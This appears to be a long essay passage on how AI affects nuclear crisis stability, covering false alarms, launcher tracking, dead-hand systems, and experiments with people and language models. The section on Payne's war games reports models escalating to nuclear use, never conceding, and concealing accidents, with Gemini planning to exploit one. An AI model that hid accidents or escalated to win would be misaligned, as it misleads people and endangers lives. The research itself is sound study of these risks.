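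In Schram's model of a war that might turn nuclear, a faster war leaves less time for accidental escalation, but speed may also make such accidents more frequent. With the numbers used earlier, a war between evenly matched sides has a 2.4% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If AI makes conventional victory come twice as fast and changes nothing else, the chance falls to 1.2%. If it also doubles the rate of accidental escalation, the chance returns to 2.4%. In this model, speed makes a nuclear exchange more likely only if it increases the rate of accidents by a larger factor than it shortens the war.

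AI may well weaken crisis stability by speeding up war, because faster weapons don't make leaders think faster. A war that lasts three days instead of six gives two governments half as much time to notice a mistake, explain it and hold back. Schram's model leaves out this loss of time. Horowitz makes a different objection, that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat and for decisions under great time pressure. That is reasonable for the largest nuclear powers, but leaders can still make a bad decision in a rush even if they have planned for it.

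### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

The arguments so far depend on somebody making a mistake about an attack or acting too quickly, but better tracking of nuclear forces could weaken crisis stability even if every warning were accurate. A country's second-strike capability depends on having some weapons an enemy can't find in time, and AI is well suited to searching large amounts of data for small signs of them.

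The Japan Times' *Pentagon's secret AI programs thwart nuclear missile strikes* (2018) reported that the United States was spending more on secret research into using AI to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. By August 2026, SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* described computer vision for tracking launchers, ships and vehicles as a mature technology that the government had been slow to adopt. SCSP, an American organisation that promotes technological competitiveness, was arguing for faster adoption, so it had a reason to stress how ready the technology is.

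The OECD's *UK Navy to Deploy AI-Powered System for Underwater Surveillance* (2025) describes British plans to track Russian submarines with hundreds of small underwater drones. Software called Lura analyses the sounds they pick up. Horowitz also discusses how sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect a missile submarine on its way to the open ocean.

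Finding one launcher is much easier than disarming a country. Suppose an attacker has the same chance of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the others. The chance that none survives depends heavily on how many there are:

| Mobile launchers | Attacker destroys each with 90% probability | Attacker destroys each with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
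| 200 | almost 0% | 13% |

A country with 200 launchers is safe from very good tracking and fairly safe even from superb tracking, but a country with ten is vulnerable to both. Chernavskikh and Palayer, who don't do a calculation, similarly expect large, varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term, while smaller forces such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan may become more vulnerable.

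The chance of destroying every launcher also depends on whether the attacker finds each one independently. If the attacker's tracking software finds every launcher on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth, it finds 90% on average. An attack on a random day then has a 90% chance of destroying all of them, however many there are, whereas with independent detection that chance would fall as the number of launchers grew. An attacker who knows whether the software is working can attack on a day when it is. A single new method that defeats a whole class of hiding places is therefore more dangerous than a gradual improvement in search.

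Horowitz gives several reasons to doubt that such tracking will work soon. The attacker has to follow all the launchers at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they move. For example, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be up to 20 kilometres away after a half-hour missile flight. If a warhead destroys vehicles within 5 kilometres, the attacker would need at least 16 warheads to cover the area where the launcher might be. With a flight time of ten minutes, the launcher could travel less than 7 kilometres, and the attacker would need at least two. Continuous tracking combined with nearby weapons is therefore much more threatening than either alone.

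Submarines are even harder to find. Small underwater drones have little power and can't easily send messages through seawater, and Horowitz thinks a useful network would need advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI. These are good objections, but some may not last. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that algorithms would take about 45 years to do mathematical research, but algorithms did it in less than ten. Faster progress in software won't change how sound travels through water, though it could help designers make better use of weak signals.

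Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. The attacker would have to disable silos, launchers, submarines and command links at about the same time. This seems unlikely in the near future against Russia or the United States, but a government could change how it operates its forces even if it thought such an attack unlikely.

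### From vulnerability to a faster launch

A country that fears losing its second strike can build more weapons, hide them better or prepare to use them sooner. The last option is usually the quickest and cheapest.

We can see the effect on launch decisions with a simple rule. Let *M* be the cost of launching on a false alarm and *L* the cost of waiting when the attack is real, because the country's weapons are destroyed before it can use them. A government should launch if the chance that the attack is real is greater than

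*M* / (*M* + *L*)

Suppose *M* is 1,000. If most of the country's weapons would survive, *L* might be only 50, and the government should demand 95% certainty. If an opponent could track and destroy almost all of them, *L* might be 1,000, and 50% certainty would be enough.

In the ordinary crisis of the Bayesian example, the secure country would never launch on the better sensor's alarms, while the vulnerable country, with the same sensor, would launch on every alarm, including 100 false ones per million occasions. The difference comes from the opponent's ability to find missiles, which no improvement in human oversight of the warning system would affect.

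A perfect warning system would remove false alarms, but not the other effects. To be ready in time, the vulnerable country might mount warheads that it used to store separately on its missiles, move its launchers onto public roads and give local commanders authority to fire, all of which make accidental and unauthorised launches more likely. The country would also have more reason to strike first. In the pre-emption example, the threshold for striking first was 80%. If being struck first would now also destroy the state's means of retaliation, raising its loss from 100 to 160, the threshold falls to 50%.

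These reactions can reinforce each other, much as in Schelling's model. When one side disperses its launchers out of fear, the other side's AI will correctly detect the movement. A nervous government may respond by raising its own alert level, which the first side will also see. But good tracking could reassure a government if it showed that the launchers were still in their garages, so the same system might calm a crisis in its early days and make it worse later.

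The indirect evidence for this channel is better than for most of the others. Chernavskikh and Palayer think fear of increasingly autonomous American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up, and the Pentagon believes China wants to be able to launch on warning. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia's 2024 doctrine names drones among the aerospace attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it has a large arsenal and could absorb the loss of some aircraft. China's build-up also began before the recent advances in AI, so ordinary missiles and sensors may explain most of it.

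### Automating the response, or delaying it

In 2019, the American strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States should build an automated response system of its own. They feared that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to recognise an attack, decide and send an order. They proposed an AI-based system that would carry out responses chosen in advance, so that an enemy couldn't hope to escape retaliation by striking quickly.

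The argument is internally consistent, and it follows from the same fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. A guaranteed response makes attacking less attractive to an enemy that thinks it can kill the president before any order goes out. But it also makes false alarms more dangerous. Barrett and colleagues assumed that a leader who receives a top-level false alarm launches a third of the time in calm conditions and half the time in a crisis. An automatic response would raise both figures to 100%, tripling the risk in calm conditions and doubling it in a crisis, unless the system received fewer false alarms than a president would.

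A supporter could reply that the system would wait for overwhelming evidence, such as nuclear explosions on American soil. Waiting would make a mistake much less likely, but the system would no longer save the missiles from being hit. It would only solve the problem of a dead president, which submarines, predelegation or surviving officers could also solve.

Few officials have supported the idea. Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said within weeks of the article that he wanted AI almost everywhere in the armed forces but not in nuclear command and control. Horowitz gives a more general reason to expect resistance: leaders dislike limiting their own options, and militaries dislike losing control of their most destructive weapons.

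Falcone and colleagues dispute that speed is necessary. They cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survived a first strike. In another analysis, the United States would have more warheads per remaining target after a Russian attack than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty.

Their alternative is "decide under attack", a posture proposed by the retired admiral James Winnefeld. A president who received a warning could order a delayed strike and cancel it if no warheads landed. If the president died or lost contact, the order would stand. This gives most of the benefit of a dead hand while leaving time to find out whether the warning was false.

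A delayed order to retaliate could cause a mistaken strike if the warning is false and the message cancelling the order doesn't arrive. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could fake signals in several systems and then disrupt communications, but they think the president would have other ways to reach the forces, because no real attack would have destroyed those channels. If a president gave delayed orders on ten false alarms, and each cancellation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one mistaken strike would be about 1%. A president who waited without giving an order would avoid that risk, but would have to trust that somebody could retaliate after an attack.

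### Does a secure second strike make states cautious about AI?

Horowitz's central claim is that the more confidence states have in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to adopt AI in dangerous ways. A state that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes of a war may think a faster but less reliable system is worth the risk, while a confident state gains little from one.

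The effect of AI also depends on how much people trust it, and Horowitz describes three stages of trust in a new technology. At first people expect too much of it and stop checking it, which is when automation bias is most dangerous. After some disappointments they trust it too little, and might ignore software that correctly identifies an alarm as false. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do. Some technologies skip the early stages. Horowitz suggests that slightly too much distrust may be a useful protection when software reports a missile attack.

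The public record gives the main claim some support. The United States, Britain and France all rely on missile submarines that are hard to find, and all have promised to keep humans involved in actions critical to nuclear decisions. North Korea, whose forces are much more vulnerable, has a law on automatic retaliation. However, the law doesn't show that North Korea has automated anything. US Strategic Command's growing enthusiasm for AI also shows that a confident state can adopt a lot of AI around its nuclear forces.

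Older cases fit less well. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and many submarines when it put Perimeter into service, but it worried more about losing its leaders than its missiles. Falcone and colleagues write that the United States adopted launch under attack in 1979 because its silos were vulnerable, although it also had submarines at sea. To cover these cases, "confidence in second-strike capability" has to include confidence that someone will be alive to give the order, and perhaps that each part of the force will survive. A definition that broad makes it easy to explain almost any decision after the fact.

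Russia is also a difficult case. It has a large and varied arsenal, yet it is developing the uncrewed Poseidon torpedo. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's sense that it is weak in conventional war, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier. That is plausible, but it is a different motive from doubt about its ability to retaliate. Poseidon might even be stabilising in one respect, since Horowitz notes that uncrewed weapons able to stay at sea or in the air for months could make a second strike more secure.

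Horowitz also offers type of government as a rival explanation. Autocrats often distrust their own officers, and might prefer a machine that can't disobey or join a coup. Russia, China and North Korea are all autocracies, so it is hard to separate the effect of autocracy from that of feeling vulnerable. China could become a useful test. As its arsenal grows and becomes more secure, its interest in risky automation should fall if Horowitz's main claim is right, but not if autocracy is the explanation. India would also test the claim, as a democracy with a fairly small arsenal.

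For now, the claim is a sensible hypothesis rather than a finding. If it is right, tracking an opponent's submarines and launchers makes the opponent more likely to hand decisions to unreliable software. A state that wanted its rivals to be careful with AI would then have some reason not to threaten their ability to retaliate.

### The claims compared

| Claim about AI | Quantity in the models | Likely effect on the risk of nuclear war | Kind of evidence |
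|---|---|---|---|
| It classifies sensor data better | False alarms and missed detections | Usually lower, but higher if leaders start to act on alarms they used to ignore | Projects under way and formal models |
| It resolves doubtful warnings faster | Resolution time and decision time | Lower, unless leaders or opponents use up the time saved | Models with little data |
| It gives leaders clearer options | Chance that a leader launches on a false alarm | Could go either way | Argument, and a survey that didn't involve AI |
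| It has too few real attacks to learn from | Error rates in a crisis | Higher | General experience of machine learning |
| It makes different sensors share errors | Chance that two sensors falsely agree | Higher | Calculation, and past faults in ordinary computers |
| Opponents can forge its inputs | Error rates, which the opponent now influences | Higher, though AI may also improve defences | Argument from known weaknesses of software |
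| People trust its reports too much | Estimated chance of attack before an alarm | Higher | Incidents in conventional operations |
| It speeds up conventional war | Rate of accidental escalation and length of the war | Higher if accidents increase by more than the war shortens | Argument and a formal model |
| It finds submarines and mobile missiles | First-strike advantage and the certainty needed to launch | Higher, especially for small arsenals | Tracking projects, and indirect evidence from China |
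| It retaliates automatically | Chance of a launch after a top-level alarm | Fewer attacks aimed at leaders, but more inadvertent launches | Argument, and the partial precedent of Perimeter |

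## Experiments with people and with language models

Much of the argument about AI in a nuclear crisis concerns how people will react to it, and researchers have begun to test this. In some experiments, people respond to a threat from an automated launch system or to advice from an algorithm. In others, language models play the leaders. These experiments replace a few of the theory's guesses with measurements, though none can reproduce the fear of a real missile warning.

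### Automated threats

In *Out of the Loop* (since retitled *Out of the Loop Again*), Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested Schelling's idea that an automatic threat might work better than a human one. They ran three survey experiments in Britain with preregistered hypotheses.

Every respondent read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, but does not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would support ignoring it. They then read a version in which Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. Putin gives the order in the human version of this threat, while in the automated version an AI system launches as soon as Russian early-warning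 sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

In the first study, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two explicit threats. The automated threat stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second study, in February 2024, dropped that sentence because a real system might well have an override. The third, in October 2024, used this milder wording with members of parliament, who each read both threats. The table compares the automated threat with the human one.

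| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Opposition to crossing the line | Higher (20% strongly opposed, against 10.9%) | No clear difference | Slightly higher |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use by mistake | About 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

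Automation lowered the MPs' support for crossing the line by about nine percentage points, even though it did not make nuclear use seem any likelier to them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Chance could also explain part of the difference, since the sample was only 117 people and the gap on the full seven-point scale was only 0.18 points.

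Making the threat explicit mattered at least as much as automating it. In the first study, the share of people who thought nuclear use was more likely than not rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so a state that makes them may later face a better-armed opponent.

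The percentages probably aren't forecasts that people would act on. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39%, yet on average they still seem to have leaned towards crossing the line. In Powell's formula, a state that would gain as much by prevailing as it would lose by quitting accepts a 39% risk only if it thinks a nuclear attack is no more than about four times as bad as losing the dispute. It is hard to believe that a British MP thinks this, even though the scenario threatens one weapon and not all-out war. People may give high percentages to express worry.

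A state considering such a system would have to weigh the extra leverage against the extra danger. Suppose, generously, that nine points less support among MPs makes Britain nine percentage points more likely to back down. In the first example of Powell's formula, prevailing was worth 20 more than quitting, and nuclear war was 1,000 worse than prevailing. The extra leverage is then worth 1.8 (9% of 20), so automation is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 0.18 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. The surveys can't show whether a real system would meet that standard, because they measured fear of accidents rather than the risk of them.

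The scenario also told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the machine was on, so they didn't have to wonder whether it existed. A real government would struggle to prove this to an opponent who can't inspect its software, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) have since argued to a wider audience, in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The MPs' results support this argument only weakly.

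### War games with a cyber weapon

Unlike people answering a survey, players in a war game have to deal with the other side's response to their decisions. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports a series of war games played by military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Some groups had a cyber exploit, a way to break into the opponent's nuclear command system.

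According to Schwartz and Horowitz's summary, many of the groups that could use an exploit in a tense crisis did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that had an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

That range is worrying, but on its own it doesn't show how many groups would have attacked without the exploit. In Soper's model, such interference has to be very reliable before it changes who wins. The groups that attacked may have believed their exploit was that reliable, or they may have decided that war was coming anyway. The games are better evidence that people would be tempted to attack than of how often they would do it, since players don't face the consequences of a real nuclear war.

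### Trusting a machine too much or too little

The war games concern attacks on a command system. A warning officer must instead decide how far to trust a system that seems to be working. Automation bias can lead an officer to miss something because the machine gave no alert, or to act on a wrong alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative.

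*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives a military example of algorithm aversion. By its account, the combat system on the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Always trusting the computer would not be safe either, since Petrov was right to distrust his in 1983.

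In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested whether 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, trusted a machine's advice too much or too little. Each cadet tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Cadets trusted the algorithm too much if they switched from a right answer to a wrong one on its advice, and too little if they kept a wrong answer when the algorithm was right. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in an earlier study.

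The cadets did better than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The opposite result was also plausible, because training might teach officers the software's limits, but pressure to act quickly might lead them to rely on it without fully understanding it.

The result is encouraging, but the survey did not closely resemble a missile warning. It took a median of 12 minutes, and cadets earned 0.1% of the marks for a course by completing it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets finished it. The cadets also differ from the public in nationality and in having chosen a military career, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training explains the difference in results.

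In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A missile-warning system should be constantly accurate, so its operators may be most at risk of these errors.

In an example with invented numbers, a warning centre has 100 false alarms a year, and its officers wrongly pass on 1% of them, so one a year reaches senior commanders. New software cuts the false alarms to ten a year. If the officers come to trust the software and pass on 20% of its false alarms, two a year reach senior commanders, twice as many as before. The software reduces the number that reach commanders only if the share that officers pass on rises less than tenfold. No one has measured that share for AI-generated missile warnings.

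### Language models as leaders

Language models may draft the assessments and options that a commander reads, so researchers study what the models tend to recommend. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated in war games among invented countries, sometimes suddenly and, in rare cases, to the use of nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

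In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated nuclear crises that ran for many turns. In each game, one language model led each of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

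On every turn, each model went through the same steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
2. It predicted what the opponent would do.
3. It announced what it intended to do.
4. It chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions adapted from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, with eight kinds of concession at the bottom and an attack on the enemy's capital and population at the top. The models received a description of each action but not its numerical score.

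The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a share of the 14 times it played.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action taken was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times.

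Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. This category starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, and only about a tenth of the actions in it seem to have been nuclear strikes. For strikes alone, Payne gives a de-escalation rate of 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix.

If each nuclear move rarely makes the opponent step back, that doesn't necessarily mean brinkmanship has failed. Most bids in an auction don't end the bidding either. If each nuclear move had an independent 25% chance of making the opponent step back, four moves would have a 68% chance of doing so at least once. The lack of concessions fits the theory less well, since some players should have found the risk too high and quit. These players sometimes reduced the violence but never conceded anything.

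In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never beat another model. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it used them every time and won 75%. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, some of them about the survival of the state, so time pressure may not be the whole cause of the difference. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it restrained, whereas a missile warning comes with a deadline of minutes.

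### Accidents in the simulation

Payne's simulation also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program could replace it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. Only the side that had the accident learned that the move was unintended.

These rates are very high. If each nuclear-level action has a 10% chance of causing an accident, ten such actions have a 65% chance of causing at least one. In the tournament, 18 of the 21 games had at least one accident. The games can't show how often real accidents happen, but they do show how the models dealt with simulated ones.

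GPT-5.2 started two strategic nuclear wars, both by accident. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other a campaign of tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. The program raised both choices to an all-out attack. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of strategic nuclear war.

No model ever told its opponent that a move had been an accident, although the program prompted the models to consider doing so. In one private explanation, Gemini wrote that its accident had probably made it look more reckless than it was, and that it would use this. The opposing models treated accidents as deliberate. GPT-5.2, for example, interpreted an accidental escalation by Claude as a sign that Claude's announcements were unreliable.

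A careful player would have given accidents more weight. Accidents affected 46 of about 650 actions, or 7%, and Claude went well beyond its announced action about 18% of the time. If Claude had accidents at the average rate, they caused roughly 39% of these escalations if the 18% includes accidents, or 28% if it doesn't.

Human leaders make the same mistake, according to research by Jervis that Pauly and McDermott cite. But governments sometimes admit to accidents, as India did two days after its missile landed in Pakistan. Payne's games suggest that if one side used language models to decide what to say about such an incident and the other used them to interpret it, the first side would stay silent and the second would be suspicious. This is a hypothesis from a game, but researchers could test it cheaply by instructing some models to disclose accidents and seeing whether their opponents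 believed them.

These accidents resemble accidental or unauthorised launches rather than false alarms, because the other side sees a real action and misjudges the intention behind it.

In the scenario closest to a false alarm, the briefing warns that the opponent is preparing a massive nuclear strike and may launch within hours. The published briefing is the same for both sides, so each is warned of an attack that the other may not have planned. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, chose strategic nuclear war on the fourth turn. Claude, playing against Gemini, noted that its intelligence had "significant gaps" and that acting on it could cause the war it was trying to prevent. It first returned its forces to their starting positions, and eventually won. One game each is far too few to show whether either model would handle a false warning well.

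### What the rules rewarded

The high rate of nuclear use depends partly on the game's scoring. The side that chooses the higher step on the ladder gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. A threat to destroy the enemy's cities counts for less until one side has used a tactical nuclear weapon, so the rules reward using one. The game ends in mutual destruction only if both sides choose strategic nuclear war on the same turn, so one side can launch an all-out attack and win.

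Some of the briefings tend to have the same effect. The one about an imminent strike says that the side that strikes first "will likely survive and dominate", which no government facing a secure second-strike capability would believe.

Payne interprets the results as a sign that the taboo against using nuclear weapons is weak in these models. The results may also show that the models responded to what the game rewarded. Researchers could check this by running the same crises under rules where everyone loses a nuclear war, and by having people play the same games. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of the findings.

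### Asking the same question five times

A second kind of test has no opponent and no scoring. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to advise a government on 151 situations written by experts. Half of the situations are about escalation in a crisis, and the rest are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The benchmark came out in August, and the current version includes runs up to October.

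In each escalation question, the model chose between no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force. Jensen and colleagues varied which country the model was advising, and sometimes added sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

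| Model | Answers threatening nuclear force | Answers using nuclear force | Questions with the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | Below 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
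| Qwen3-235B | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study, but in fewer than one in 10,000 of its answers here. The length of Payne's games can't explain the difference, because at a rate of 0.01% a turn, even forty turns would bring the chance of nuclear use to only 0.4%. The difference must come mainly from the set-up, which in Payne's games included an opponent that was also escalating, a score to win and often a deadline. Neither figure measures how often GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

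The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asks a model only once can't tell whether a second try would produce different advice. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five on average, an adviser who wants that answer and asks five times has a 67% chance of getting it at least once.

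Consistency isn't the same as caution, however. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

The country in the question had a larger effect than the added sentences. Averaged over all eight models, 31% of the answers to North Korea chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 10% of the answers to the United States. The sentences about survival and a strategic strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the effect was significant for only three models. Jensen and colleagues note that some of the differences between countries may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

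An analyst who used such a model to predict what North Korea would do might still overestimate the danger, which would make a false alarm more convincing. The benchmark tests advice, not forecasts, so this is only a possibility.

In the multiple-choice format, only one of the five options is peaceful, and the model can't ask for more information or wait for a second sensor. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers, usually to combine existing options or attach conditions to them. We have no answers from human experts to compare with, so we don't know whether a model that threatens nuclear force 10% of the time is more or less aggressive than a general.

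Both studies also used models that companies have since replaced, and neither tested the strongest public models of December 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Newer models might be more consistent or more cautious, but the contrast between the two results for GPT-5.2 is a reason not to conclude this from one kind of test.

### A test with a warning officer

No published experiment seems to test how a warning officer judges an AI-generated missile alarm, though the armed forces may have run such tests in secret. The cadets had a machine adviser, but they were identifying targets. The MPs were the possible victims of an AI launch system. In Payne's games and the benchmark, the decision-maker was a language model.

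It wouldn't be hard to design an experiment in which officers in a simulated command post receive alarms, some from ordinary software and some from an AI system that also states its confidence. The researchers would record how long each officer took to resolve an alarm and how many false alarms each passed on. Barrett and colleagues had no such measurements for their fault tree.

Good officers should make very few mistakes, which makes it hard to compare their error rates with different types of software. To distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 2% with reasonable confidence, the researchers would need about 2,300 false alarms for each type. With a hundred officers in each group, each officer would face 23 false alarms. Serious alarms are rare on a real shift, so officers would soon find them much more routine in the experiment.

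The armed forces could make the test more realistic by slipping an occasional simulated attack into an ordinary shift. They would have to keep the simulation well separated from the live system to avoid repeating the false alarm of November 1979.
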